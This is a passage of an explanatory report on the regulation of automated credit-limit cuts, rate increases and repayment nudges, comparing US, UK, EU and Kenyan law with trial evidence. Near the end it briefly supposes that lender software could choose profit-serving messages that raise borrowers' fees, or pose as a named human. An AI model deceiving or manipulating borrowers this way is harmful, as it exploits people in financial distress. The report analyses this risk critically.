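Even a lender that cared only about profit would have reason to run the holdout, because it costs little compared with the loss it could reveal. Suppose every flagged account resembles the borrower's and faces the same $300 cut. Under the earlier profit formula, if the cuts do not affect default, each one saves the lender $10.80 in provisions, so leaving 500 accounts uncut costs $5,400. If the cuts raise default from 9% to 12%, each one leaves the lender about $31 worse off, so cutting the other 9,500 accounts loses nearly $300,000.

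That calculation leaves out the cost of analysts, secure records and outside auditors. It also does not help a lender that flags only 400 accounts a year, because a 5% holdout would contain 20 people and reveal almost nothing. Small lenders that buy the same software could instead share one audit, with the vendor collecting results from all of them. Until they have those results, a low cap on automatic cuts would be a cheaper safeguard.

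The other common objection is that lenders and vendors regard their models as trade secrets and fear that borrowers who knew the rules would game them. The US guidance acknowledges that a vendor may not give a bank its code, data or methods, but still regards it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model and monitor its results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Algorithmic Transparency Requirements for Lending Platforms Using Automated Decision Systems* proposes that lenders and their software suppliers disclose decision models to bank examiners on request. This meets most of the objection, because examiners can keep the models confidential and have no reason to game them. It does less to address lenders that bank examiners don't supervise, and the same proposal notes gaps in the oversight of financial technology companies.

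A holdout audit can avoid much of the dispute over access, since the auditor needs to know only which accounts were randomly exempted from the automated changes, which credit limits fell and which borrowers defaulted. The auditor can measure the harm from these records without seeing the code, and would need to examine the system only to find out why the harm occurred.

Lenders also worry that an audit creates evidence against them, though they may be less willing to mention this. ECOA protects the results of some voluntary tests from disclosure if the lender corrects the problems it finds, but it does not protect ordinary analysis of loan files. A regulator could reduce this worry by treating lenders that find and repair harm more leniently than those that never looked.

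## Legal limits on changing credit terms

A holdout audit takes about a year, and a lender's harmful rule keeps hurting borrowers in the meantime. Legislators can avoid this delay by directly restricting changes to credit terms, regardless of how accurate the lender's model is. They have restricted changes to interest rates most strictly. Most of their rules on credit limits concern increases, and few stop lenders from cutting limits.

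### Raising the rate on an old debt

In the United States, a card issuer generally cannot raise the rate on money that a customer has already borrowed. The ban comes from the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009. The Federal Reserve Board (2010) gave these dates for its main parts:

- August 20, 2009: 45 days' notice of rate increases and other significant changes
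- February 22, 2010: limits on the increases themselves
- August 22, 2010: regular reviews of increases already made

The detailed rule is in Regulation Z, which implements the federal law on credit disclosures. CFPB's *§ 1026.55 Limitations on increasing annual percentage rates, fees, and charges* applies the ban even if the issuer warned the customer in advance what would trigger an increase. A contract term that raised the rate on her balance whenever her wages arrived late would therefore have no effect. The main exceptions allow an increase when:

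- a public index that the issuer does not control, such as a published prime rate, goes up
- a promotional rate ends, if it lasted at least six months and the issuer disclosed the later rate
- a hardship arrangement ends, in which case the old rate can return
- the customer is more than 60 days late with a minimum payment

After an increase for late payment, the issuer must restore the old rate on the earlier balance if the customer makes the next six minimum payments on time.

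New purchases have less protection. After the account's first year, the issuer can charge a higher rate on purchases made more than 14 days after sending notice. If the lender notifies the borrower on March 10 that her rate will rise from 20% to 30%, her $1,600 balance and anything she buys through March 24 stay at 20%. Later purchases accrue interest at 30% starting on April 24.

The same rule complicates automatic rate cuts, because an issuer can lower a rate at any time but can't raise it again unless an exception applies. Software that lowered the borrower's rate after a good month could not simply raise it again after a bad one.

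Issuers must also reconsider most rate increases at least every six months, which a lender that can reassess borrowers every 24 hours should be able to do. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.59 Reevaluation of rate increases*, the issuer reviews either the factors behind the increase or those it now uses to price similar new accounts. It must make any required reduction within 45 days, though the rate need not return to its earlier level. According to the law firm Hudson Cook (2018), CFPB examiners found that some issuers had missed accounts and that others had withheld reductions by adding conditions the law does not allow.

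### What the ban did to prices and access

Lenders object to rules like these because, if they cannot charge a borrower more when she becomes riskier, they may charge everyone more from the start or lend to fewer people. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, tested this with records covering about 90% of US credit card balances.

Before the CARD Act, about half of the accounts carrying debt each year had an interest rate increase of the kind the act now restricts. Afterwards, almost none did. Before the act, lenders charged about 0.3 percentage points more interest for every 10 points of lower credit score, whether the score was low when the account opened or fell later. After the act, they still charged 0.26 percentage points more for a score that was 10 points lower at opening, but only 0.07 percentage points more for a later fall of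 10 points.

Some of the old increases more than covered the extra risk. When customers with good scores paid less than 30 days late, the typical price of their borrowing, including fees, rose by 15.5 percentage points the next month. Even after higher losses from default, lenders earned an annual return of 10.7% on these accounts, compared with 9.8% on accounts with no such late payment. When customers with subprime scores paid slightly late, lenders raised their prices by even more but still lost money on them over the next year.

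Nelson estimated who gained from the ban by building a model of the market and imposing the act's pricing restrictions on it. Average prices paid fell, and consumers as a group were better off at every level of credit score. The one-off gain was about $600 for a subprime consumer and more than $1,000 for one with a higher score. Much of this gain came from lenders' profits, and the rest came largely from the insurance value of being able to keep a good rate after one's risk rose.

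But the objection was right about some borrowers. For over 30% of the safest subprime borrowers, the new price was more than they were willing to pay. The subprime borrowers who gained most already had a card at a good rate, and their scores had recently fallen. Young people and long-time subprime borrowers looking for a new card did worse. A ban on repricing would therefore help the borrower with the late wage, partly at the expense of people who don't yet have a card.

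The overall gain also depended on lenders having had wide margins. Nelson estimates that markups had exceeded 40% for the median subprime customer. When the model started with no markup, the same restrictions pushed every rate above 150% and almost nobody borrowed. A regulator considering copying the CARD Act should first find out how much its lenders earn above their costs. High interest rates alone don't prove that margins are wide, because an app lender charging 200% may also have very high losses.

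Nelson's model assumes that how much people borrow does not affect how risky they become. If protection from rate increases encourages them to borrow more, the gains are smaller. The model also leaves out any defaults that higher rates cause, and counting those defaults would make the gains larger.

Other research on the act is divided. Mahoney, in *Economics of Credit Card Markets*, reports that the act's limits on fees cut borrowing costs, with no evidence that lenders raised interest or reduced credit in response. But Han, Keys and Li (2017), whom Nelson cites, compared mailed card offers with offers for other financial products and concluded that the act partly reduced the supply of subprime cards.

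### Consent and checks before a higher limit

Many customers of the Turkish bank in the earlier experiment had agreed in advance to automatic limit increases. Several countries now either reject such general consent or require the lender to check that the borrower could afford the higher limit.

| Place | Who has to start or agree to the increase | What the lender must check |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The customer. A 2018 law bans unsolicited offers of higher card limits, even to people who agreed to receive them | Whether she could repay the whole new limit within three years (since January 2019) |
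| India | The borrower. Rules for digital lenders required her explicit consent to each increase from 2022 and an explicit request from 2025 | The request, which the lender must evaluate and keep on record |
| European Union | The consumer, who must both request the credit and agree to it (since November 20, 2026) | Her ability to repay, before a significant increase |
| United Kingdom | The lender may propose an increase, but card customers can refuse it or opt out of all increases | Affordability, before a significant increase |
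| United States | The lender may raise a card limit without asking | Whether she could make the minimum payments (since February 2010) |

The checks differ in strictness. Suppose the lender is considering a $3,000 limit for the borrower at 20% interest. A US issuer whose minimum payment is the month's interest plus 1% of the balance would check whether she could pay about $80 a month if she used the whole limit. The Australian test is whether she could repay the $3,000 within three years, which would take about $111 a month. A borrower with $90 a month to spare would pass the US test but fail the Australian one.

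Article 17 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), prohibits granting credit to consumers "without their prior request and explicit agreement". The preamble gives unilateral increases in card and overdraft limits as an example. Member states had until November 20, 2025 to pass the necessary laws (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Lenders may still advertise, but it is less clear whether a borrower makes a "prior request" by tapping an app button that offers her $1,000 more. If courts accept the tap as a request, lenders can comply without changing much.

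Consent is a weak safeguard for people who are short of money, because they are the most likely to give it. An affordability check protects them better if the lender uses the information it has. For example, a lender that reads a borrower's bank account every day would struggle to claim that it didn't know about three new payday loans.

### Why so few rules restrict cuts

A US card issuer can cut a customer's limit until she has no credit left to use, according to the CFPB's *Can my credit card issuer reduce my credit limit?*. The issuer does not have to warn her first. NAFCU's *Decreasing Credit Limits; Mention the Blog*, written for credit unions, quotes the only restriction on timing, which requires the issuer to give 45 days' notice before charging a fee or penalty rate for a balance over the new limit. This rule would have stopped CompuCredit from cutting a limit below the balance and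 immediately charging a fee, but the cut itself would have been legal.

Lenders have a good argument for this freedom. An unused limit is the lender's money, and a law that kept the limit open would force it to lend to someone it expected to default. Lenders also need to act quickly, because if they have to give a month's warning, a borrower in trouble or a thief who has her card can spend the remaining $400 first.

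International capital standards favor credit limits that banks can cancel at any time. They count 10% of the unused part of such a limit as lending, compared with 40% for most other commitments. A rule against cutting limits could therefore make a customer's unused $400 count as $160 of lending instead of $40, and lenders would probably offer smaller limits to begin with.

Legislators may also have found the harm from credit limit increases easier to see than the harm from cuts. Households with too much debt appear in statistics, but lenders do not record when a cut leaves someone unable to pay for a car repair.

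These are good reasons to let lenders cut limits, but they do not justify sudden cuts on thin evidence. US law already has a stricter model for credit lines secured on a home. Regulation Z limits a lender's ability to change the terms of these lines, as the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.9* notes. The lender can reduce such a line only for listed reasons. One is a material change in the borrower's finances that gives the lender reason to believe she will not be able to repay, and wages that arrive nine days late would probably not be enough. The lender must also send her written notice, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

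EU and UK law partly protect borrowers. A lender that ends or suspends a customer's right to draw on open-ended credit must have objectively justified reasons and tell the customer what they are. However, a lender could argue that cutting a limit from $2,000 to $1,700 leaves that right in place. The EU's 2023 directive also requires banks to give 30 days' notice before reducing an overdraft, so legislators evidently thought warning customers was worth the risk that some would spend the money before the cut.

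### Payment dates and repeated debits

Rules on collection are mostly meant to stop lenders from repeatedly trying to debit an empty account. Since July 2014, a UK payday lender with authority to charge a borrower's card has had to stop after two failed attempts, and it cannot use that authority to take part payments. The near-daily debits that a PalmPay customer described in Nigeria would break the UK rule.

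In the US, a 2017 CFPB rule bars payday lenders and some other high-cost lenders from trying to withdraw money from a borrower's account again after two failed attempts in a row, unless the borrower gives new authorisation. Lenders had to comply from March 30, 2025, but two days earlier the CFPB said it would not prioritise enforcement. The rule does not cover ordinary credit cards, but card issuers cannot take money from a customer's current account at the same bank to repay card debt unless the customer has authorised regular payments in writing.

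Rules that limit failed payment attempts protect borrowers less when the lender has a daily bank feed. The lender can wait until wages arrive and take the full payment at the first attempt. This complies with a two-attempt rule but can leave the borrower unable to pay her rent. To prevent this, a regulator would have to protect a minimum balance or require the lender to keep to an agreed date. US card law comes close to the second, since the due date must generally be the same day each month. A lender can move the date to suit a borrower's new payday, but its software cannot keep changing the date to follow her wages.

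The CARD Act leaves a gap in its limits on raising required payments. When an issuer raises the rate on new purchases, Regulation Z limits how fast it can make the customer repay the older, protected balance. The issuer may keep the old repayment method, spread the balance over at least five years, or at most double the percentage due each month. These limits do not apply if the issuer raises only the minimum payment. CUInsight's *Notifying members of credit card limit changes* lists a higher minimum payment among the changes that require notice. Even the cap at double is lenient, given that doubling the minimum payment raised defaults at first in the Mexican experiment.

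Consumer groups also warned the Federal Reserve Board that issuers might set minimum payments so high that customers would fall 60 days behind, which would let the issuers raise the rate on their old balances. The Board replied in part that paying more each month can make borrowing cheaper, and it did not impose a general cap.

Some laws require lenders to ease the terms for borrowers who are already struggling. Under the EU directive, lenders should, where appropriate, offer reasonable forbearance, such as lower payments or a longer repayment period, before going to court. FCA rules require UK lenders to treat customers in arrears with forbearance, and since November 2024 the FCA has expected them to give more support to customers who have not yet missed a payment but are likely to.

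The UK also has a rule for people who never miss a payment but hardly reduce their debt. Since September 2018, card issuers have had to act when a customer is in persistent debt, meaning that over 18 months she has paid more in interest and charges than in principal. At 18 months the issuer must prompt her to pay more if she can afford to, and at about 27 months it must remind her. If she is still in persistent debt at 36 months, it must propose a way to repay within a reasonable period, usually three or four years. If she can't afford that, it must help her, for example by reducing her interest. If she doesn't respond, or could pay more but refuses, it must suspend her card.

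A lender can push a borrower into persistent debt just by raising her rate. If the borrower with the late wage pays $50 a month on her $1,600 balance at 20% and buys nothing new, over 18 months she pays about $415 in interest and repays $485 of the debt, which narrowly keeps her out of persistent debt. At 30%, the same payments cover about $676 of interest and $224 of debt, which puts her well inside the definition. Three years later, the issuer might have to lower the rate again.

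### App lending in Kenya

Kenya's digital lenders had KSh153.8 billion (about $1.18 billion) in outstanding loans in June 2026, double the amount a year earlier (The Rio Times, *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year*, 2026). The country had 281 licensed digital lenders on October 1 (Capital FM, *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281*, 2026).

The Central Bank of Kenya (2022) began licensing app lenders in April 2022. Its regulations also banned lenders from collecting debt through threats or by messaging a borrower's phone contacts. A draft replacement from the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) extended the rules to other lenders that do not take deposits, and the bank has since published new regulations.

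Under one of the new rules, a payment goes first to the sum borrowed, then to fees, and last to interest, according to Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans*, which also reports that analysts find the order unclear. If a borrower owes KSh10,000 plus KSh500 in fees and KSh1,000 in interest, and the lender collects KSh6,000, she still owes KSh4,000 of the original loan. If the lender could take interest and fees first, she would owe KSh5,500 of it. At 10% monthly interest on the remaining loan, the new order saves her KSh150 in the next month. This helps borrowers whose lenders take small amounts whenever money appears, but it doesn't stop a lender from taking money the borrower needs for rent.

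Both the 2022 regulations and the 2025 draft exclude banks, which provide some of Kenya's most widely used phone credit. One example is Fuliza, an overdraft on the M-Pesa mobile-money service that recovers its debt from money coming into the customer's account. A separate draft framework from March 2026 would cover banks, financial technology firms and mobile-money providers. It would require lenders to prove that borrowers can repay before issuing a loan, according to TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans*. Lenders would have to repeat this test often for loans that last only a month.

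### The late wage under US and UK law

Suppose the borrower has had her card for more than a year, is up to date with her payments, and has agreed to nothing since she opened the account. Her lender is considering a lower limit, a higher rate on her existing debt, and a larger minimum payment.

| Change without her agreement | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the limit from $2,000 to $1,700 | Lawful at once, with notice afterwards | Usually lawful if the contract allows it |
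| Raise the rate on the $1,600 from 20% to 30% | Unlawful | Probably unlawful if one late wage is the only reason |
| Double the minimum payment | Lawful after 45 days' notice | Possible if the contract fairly allows it, but the lender must help if she can't pay |

Whether a UK lender could raise her rate is less certain because the rule is less rigid. The lender needs a valid reason, and under FCA guidance a change in the customer's risk is one, but a single missed payment generally is not. A late wage with no missed payment is even weaker evidence. If her hours had fallen permanently, the lender would have a better case. Even then, under commitments that UK card issuers made in 2010, she would have 60 days to reject the increase, close the account and pay off the debt at the old rate. The Consumer Duty applies to all three changes, even those the contract permits.

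In both countries, the lender has the freest hand with limit cuts, the change for which experiments provide the least evidence.

### Letting software ease terms but not tighten them

One proposal would fill this gap by letting software ease a borrower's terms on its own but requiring a person to approve any change that tightens them. Postponing a due date by mistake usually costs the lender a little interest (about $8 for a nine-day delay on a $1,600 debt), whereas cutting credit by mistake can leave a borrower unable to get to work.

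At half an hour per approval, the lender with a million cards that makes 5,000 cuts a quarter would need 2,500 hours of staff time, or about five full-time reviewers. At $20 a case, approval would cost $100,000, about twice what the cuts save. Under the earlier profit formula, for a borrower with an 8% risk of default, approval would cost more than the cut saved unless the cut was larger than about $625. The borrower has only $400 unused, so the lender would lose money by cutting her limit. That may be the best feature of the proposal, because people with small limits are least able to absorb a cut.

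The lender could instead give reviewers three minutes per case, which would reduce the cost to $10,000 but make their approval nearly worthless. Lenders might also offer lower initial limits, as they might under any rule that makes limits harder to cut.

A gambler's credit limit is a harder problem because easier terms can be harmful. A borrower might never have missed a payment, but her weekly deposits with betting firms have risen from $50 to $400, mostly after midnight, and she has taken out two payday loans. She carries a balance and pays interest, so a model built on the profit formula might well assign her a $3,000 limit. The proposal would classify this as easing and allow it without human review. A person would review the decision only if the lender wanted to cut her limit, which might be what she needs.

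Great Britain has banned gambling with credit cards since April 2020, but a borrower can still put her groceries on the card and bet with her wages.

The lender can withhold a credit limit increase that the borrower has not asked for with almost no harm to her. If she does ask for one, a person should review the whole pattern of her transactions and talk to her before deciding. If she asks for a lower limit, the software should reduce it immediately, before she changes her mind.

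The proposal works better if it sorts changes by what they do to the borrower's debt and her cash instead of by whether they look generous:

- Software could act alone to lower a rate, waive a fee, move a due date at no extra cost, or make a cut that the borrower requested.
- A higher limit would need her request and an affordability check.
- A limit cut or a larger payment would need a person's approval, except that software could freeze a card at once for suspected fraud and have a person review it the same day.
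- Nobody could raise the rate on an existing debt outside narrow exceptions like those in the CARD Act.

The last restriction is stricter than human approval and has better evidence behind it. Nelson found that a ban benefited consumers overall, at least in a market with wide margins. A reviewer asked to check thousands of rate increases would probably approve most of them.

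## Should controls on lenders come before nudges to borrowers?

Rules on credit terms can take years to pass, but a lender that sees that a borrower's wages are late can send a text the same day. Lenders, regulators and charities have therefore often tried to help by changing what borrowers see, for example with a payment reminder or a higher suggested repayment. Critics argue that society should control the lender's system before trying to nudge borrowers. That order makes sense for changes to credit terms and for messages that sell credit, but much less sense for a plain reminder.

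### What counts as a nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge alters people's behaviour by changing how they see a choice, without removing any option or much changing what the options cost. A lender that changes the amount, date, rate or limit in a contract is changing its terms rather than nudging the borrower, even if the change is helpful.

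| What the lender does | Nudge or change of terms? |
|---|---|
| Reminds the borrower three days before a payment is due | Nudge. She owes the same sum on the same day and can ignore the message |
| Moves her due date to just after payday | Change of terms. Only the message offering her the new date is a nudge |
| Shows her a larger credit limit when her bank balance is low | Nudge if she already had that credit. Change of terms if the lender has just added it |
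| Sets her automatic payment at $80 when the minimum is $50 | Nudge if she knows about it and can easily change it back |

A nudge does not always help the person it influences. Suppose a borrower has $40 in the bank and her card app displays "$400 available" in large type. The display is a nudge because it changes neither her options nor any price, but it encourages her to borrow when she is shortest of cash. If the app instead announces a new $3,000 limit, the lender has changed her terms and has also chosen to do so when she is most tempted to use the extra credit.

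Whether the default $80 payment leaves the borrower free to choose depends partly on whether she notices it. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) warns that changing a default people are unaware of could be a "mandate by subterfuge", because they don't know they can opt out. If she has only $60 in her account, the payment also fails and she may owe a fee, so ignoring the default is no longer nearly free.

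### The argument for controls first

The case for controlling lenders before nudging borrowers rests on five claims:

1. The lender sets the terms, and the borrower can rarely see or refuse the process behind them.
2. Nudges do little to reduce debt, or they move the problem elsewhere.
3. A system built for profit may choose nudges that serve the lender, and only checks on outcomes can tell.
4. Attention to borrowers' behaviour can weaken support for rules on lenders.
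5. Waiting for controls costs borrowers less than acting without them.

Someone could accept everything except the claim about waiting and still want regulators to write rules at the same time as lenders send reminders. The argument about order therefore depends on how much harm waiting does, which varies widely between kinds of action.

### Who can refuse

The borrower whose limit fell to $1,700 did not choose the new limit and cannot inspect the model or rule that produced it. But she can stop sharing her bank data, look for another card, or ask for a review where the law allows one. She could learn about these options from a well-timed message.

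Some evidence suggests that nudges to borrowers work when they come from someone other than the lender. Common Cents Lab's *Can reducing friction help people avoid overdraft fees?* describes a trial with about 4,000 users of Charlie, a money-management app. After a user paid an overdraft fee, the app sent a message with a button linking to the page for opting out of their bank's overdraft service. The messages reduced overdraft costs by about $23 a person, or 9% of what these users paid in a year.

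The button was useful because it led to a real choice. Since 2010, US rules have required banks to get a customer's agreement before charging her for overdrafts on cash-machine withdrawals and debit-card payments. Borrowers usually have no such choice when a lender automatically cuts their credit limit. If a borrower disconnects her bank account in protest, the lender may treat the missing data as another warning sign. A nudge can help borrowers use a right they already have, but in this case a regulator would have to create the right first.

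### A fee limit and a disclosure in the same law

The US CARD Act restricts late fees, over-limit fees and rate increases on existing card debt. It also includes a nudge to borrowers. Since February 2010, card statements have had to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months, alongside the cost of paying only the minimum.

In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) used records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks to measure the effects of the 2009 CARD Act's controls on lenders and its nudges to borrowers. They compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which banks run in much the same way but the act does not cover.

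| | Fee limits | 36-month disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Fees fell by 1.6% of average balances a year | The share of accounts paying about the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3% |
| Estimated saving per year | $11.9 billion | At most about $57 million |

The fee limits saved cardholders about 200 times as much as the disclosure did. People with credit scores below 660 saved the most, about $58 per account each year, compared with about $8 for everyone else.

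Banks had warned that they would recover lost fees through higher interest. Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate was that banks recovered none of the fees this way, although they could rule out only a recovery of more than 61%. Even at 61%, cardholders would have saved about $4.6 billion a year, about 80 times the most the disclosure could have saved them. The study covers about two years after the act, so it cannot show whether banks later found new ways to charge.

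The comparison is a little unfair to the disclosure, because a law can stop a fee directly, while a disclosure works only if the customer reads it, and many people who bank online never open their statements. The fee limits also included something very like a nudge, since the act let a bank charge for going over the limit only if the customer had opted in. Over-limit fees account for about three-fifths of the fall in fees for people with low credit scores.

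A default can be powerful when the law sets it and the lender has to obey. This blurs the line between controls and nudges, but it supports dealing with the lender first. If Congress had only warned cardholders about over-limit fees, banks could have kept charging everyone who missed the warning.

Rules can also do harm, so controls on lenders need testing too. In *Making Consumer Finance Work*, Sarin (2019) used data on every bank and zip code to examine three US reforms after the financial crisis. Changes to credit cards and overdrafts made consumers better off, but a reform of the debit-card market made them worse off.

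### Better-informed borrowers with the same debts

The American disclosure used neutral language and a dull table, so a better nudge might have done more. The FCA tested this with three card lenders. A typical £1,000 balance would take 18 and a half years to clear at the minimum payment, which falls as the debt falls, but a fixed £25 a month would clear it in about five years and save more than £750 in interest.

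*Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised trials covering 183,441 cardholders. In one, a colourful chart on the front of the monthly statement showed how long the debt would take to repay at different payment amounts. In the other, people who automatically paid the minimum received a similar chart by letter or email, with messages that urged them to repay faster and explained how to set up a fixed payment.

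The charts on statements had no measurable effect on debt after six statements. The letters and emails led one or two people in every 100 to change their automatic payments. At the two lenders that sent letters, average debt was lower by £37 to £59 after four statements, depending on the version, but the difference did not last. People had mostly brought forward payments they would have made anyway.

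A follow-up survey asked cardholders how long it would take to repay a £1,030 debt at the minimum payment. Of those who had received no letter, 96% guessed too low, compared with 93% of those who had received one. Only 2.9% of those invited replied, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that the letters taught some people about repayment times without changing what they owed.

The regulator also tested a stronger measure than providing information. *The semblance of success in nudging consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 40,708 new UK credit cards. Customers who set up automatic payments online normally see three options: the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance. The website left out the minimum for customers in the treatment group, but they could still get it by phoning or by choosing a very low fixed amount.

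The initial results looked very good. The share of customers who set up automatic minimum payments fell from 37% to 10%, and six months later, 23% fewer customers were paying exactly the minimum. Based only on the change in payment settings, an analyst would have predicted that debt would fall by about 4.5%.

Debt did not measurably fall. The nudged customers owed £4 more on average, with a margin of error of about £34. Many had chosen fixed payments barely above the minimum. Others made fewer extra manual payments, and some set up no automatic payment, which raised missed payments by about 0.4 percentage points. None of this led to more serious arrears.

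Bank records suggest that a lack of spare cash kept some borrowers from repaying faster when a website presented their options differently. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues could see daily bank balances for some of the customers, and about half of these people had run their balances down to roughly zero at some point in the 90 days before they opened the card.

Defenders of nudging reasonably argue that a message costs so little that even a small benefit can justify it, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. Chater and Loewenstein cite a review of 126 trials by two US government nudge units, in which the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, far below the 8.7 points reported in academic journals. For a programme that costs a few cents a person, 1.4 points may still be good value. That is a reason to send a harmless message, but not to expect it to help borrowers as much as a lower interest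 rate would.

### Reminders that move the cost

Reminders have a better record than advice about debt, because people forget to pay bills. But reminders can lead people to avoid a fee on one account and incur one on another. Medina (2021), in *Side Effects of Nudging*, tested phone reminders about upcoming card payments with users of a financial management app in Brazil. The trial ran over two billing cycles in late 2015 and included 26,069 users, according to its registration, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance*.

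The reminders cut late fees on credit cards by 14% but raised overdraft fees on current accounts by 9%. People who had used overdrafts before paid 5% more in total fees, while everyone else paid 15% less. In an earlier version of the study, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (2020), 31% of the users who avoided a late card payment incurred an overdraft fee instead.

A payment reminder could easily cost a borrower money if her wages are late. Suppose she has $30 in the bank and a reminder prompts her to make her $50 card payment. She avoids a $25 late fee but pays a $35 overdraft fee, so she loses $10. Her card lender would still record the payment as on time.

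Reminders may still be useful despite these results. Most users in Brazil gained, and a lender with a daily bank feed could avoid much of the harm by checking the balance first. If the account cannot cover the payment, the lender could use the same data that lets it tighten terms to offer a later date instead of urging the borrower to pay.

Warnings about the overdraft itself have saved money. *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope With Limited Attention* (Ben-David, Mintz and Sade, 2024) reports an experiment with Mint, a North American budgeting app. Mint's machine-learning model estimated the chance that a user's balance would fall below zero in the coming week and triggered an email when it was high. The researchers randomly assigned 39,607 users to receive no email, the app's old message, or one of two simpler messages.

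Over four months in 2018, the old message saved each user about $9 in fees. A simpler one that stressed avoiding fees saved about $25, while one that stressed saving money saved about $14. Most of the benefit went to people on middle and high incomes. People on low incomes may have avoided looking at bad news, had too many other worries, or overdrawn because they had no better way to borrow. In that last case, rewording the message would not have helped them much.

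An Australian bank had some success with messages sent after customers made high-cost credit card transactions. UNSW BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions* describes a year-long trial with 325,195 card accounts. Whenever customers in the treatment group used their cards for gambling, cash advances or similar transactions, the bank immediately messaged them about the fee and the higher interest rate. Customers who received messages made about 6% fewer of these transactions. Gambling payments fell by 14.5% and cash advances by 9.7%, with no sign that people had switched to their debit cards.

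The saving was small, about A$4.35 a year for each affected customer, but it was largest among groups that tend to be financially vulnerable. That is encouraging, because the poorest users gained least from the Mint warnings. For someone who gambles on credit, a 14.5% reduction helps less than Great Britain's outright ban, although the messages leave other customers free to choose.

Messages sent to people who are already behind have modest effects. In *Behavioral Messages and Debt Repayment* (2026), texts to 7,063 late-paying customers of a Colombian bank made them 4% less likely to be late. The effect was larger for people with better credit scores and lasted longer when the message appealed to social norms. In a second experiment, similar messages did not keep up-to-date customers from falling behind. That is discouraging for a lender that hopes to use bank data to step in early, since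 most of the people it would message have not yet missed a payment.

### Messages chosen for profit

Lenders and borrowers often want the same thing. Both gain when a borrower remembers a payment she can afford. A defender of nudging could add that lenders have a strong incentive to find messages that prevent default, and that competition and laws against misleading customers will deal with cases where lenders' and borrowers' interests conflict.

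A card lender's interests differ from a borrower's when she cannot pay everyone. The lender would like her to pay the card before the rent, and its software will not take the rent into account unless somebody programs it to. Suppose the lender tests two messages, each on a group of 1,000 borrowers. One reminds them of the due date and offers a later date. The other urges them to pay today to protect their credit limit. A late payment costs a borrower $30 and an overdraft costs $35.

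| Message | Borrowers who pay on time | Late fees | Overdraft fees | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder with a later date | 850 | $4,500 | $700 | $5,200 |
| Urgent warning | 880 | $3,600 | $2,800 | $6,400 |

Software that maximises on-time payments would choose the urgent message, even though it costs this group $1,200 more in fees. This could happen without anyone intending it, and a compliance officer who read both messages might not notice the problem, because both could be accurate. The lender would see the difference only if it added up the fees across all of a borrower's accounts, which it could do with her bank data.

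Commercial systems already optimise messages for the lender's results. Persado, which sells AI-written marketing text, says its software produces wording predicted to increase "engagement, conversion, and business impact", and that its billing emails and text reminders raise the share of payments that arrive on time. That may be good for many borrowers, but the share of on-time payments also rose in the example above.

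Research systems have similar goals. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) developed AI agents to negotiate with people in debt, and improved them mainly to recover a larger share of the debt and negotiate more efficiently. The tests used artificial debt records that reduced each person's finances to assets, average income and average expenses. An agent with only those figures could not recognise the problem of the borrower whose wage is nine days late, because her average income has not changed.

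So far, AI collectors seem less persuasive than people. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues studied phone calls to borrowers who had fallen behind, using a randomised experiment and a comparison around a cut-off. AI callers recovered substantially less than human callers. Bringing in a human caller six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones.

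This weakens the fear that AI callers can talk anyone into paying, at least for the system that Choi and colleagues tested, though models have improved quickly since then. Those callers may have lacked a personal relationship with the borrower. In an older trial, reported in *A Personal Touch*, text reminders from two microlenders reliably improved repayment only when they named the borrower's loan officer and that officer had served her before. People may feel an obligation to someone they know. If so, a lender might be tempted to give its software a human name, which would exploit that feeling without offering the borrower a real relationship.

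None of these trials both used AI to write a different message for each borrower and measured the borrower's total fees and debts. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Behavioral Nudges to Improve Credit Card Repayment in the Dominican Republic* describes a new trial of repayment messages that has no results yet.

Anyone can recognise a false deadline or a threat by reading it, so the claim that only outcome checks can expose a harmful nudge goes slightly too far. But reading the nudges would not have revealed that they would lead to overdraft fees in Brazil, or to missed payments in the British trial, where the regulator had chosen the nudge and wanted borrowers to benefit. A lender has less reason than a regulator to look for such effects. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues point out that card companies gain nothing by testing or publicising ways to reduce debt, because they earn interest on it.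 A second lender in their trial withdrew after the early results showed an even larger change in payment choices.

### Changing people or changing systems

Chater and Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who spent much of their careers designing nudges, now think their field made a mistake. They distinguish the "i-frame", which treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour (for example, by giving the borrower a budgeting tip), from the "s-frame", which looks at the rules and institutions around people (for example, by banning lenders from raising the rate on her old debt).

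Chater and Loewenstein's main worry is that efforts to change individual behaviour (the i-frame) crowd out efforts to change the system (the s-frame). In one experiment they cite, people who heard about a possible nudge towards green energy became less willing to support a carbon tax. Their support for the tax rose when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. In another, Japanese households who had to report their own energy-saving actions supported a carbon tax less than other households did. Chater and Loewenstein also argue that companies exploit this effect, citing the oil company BP, which promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator.

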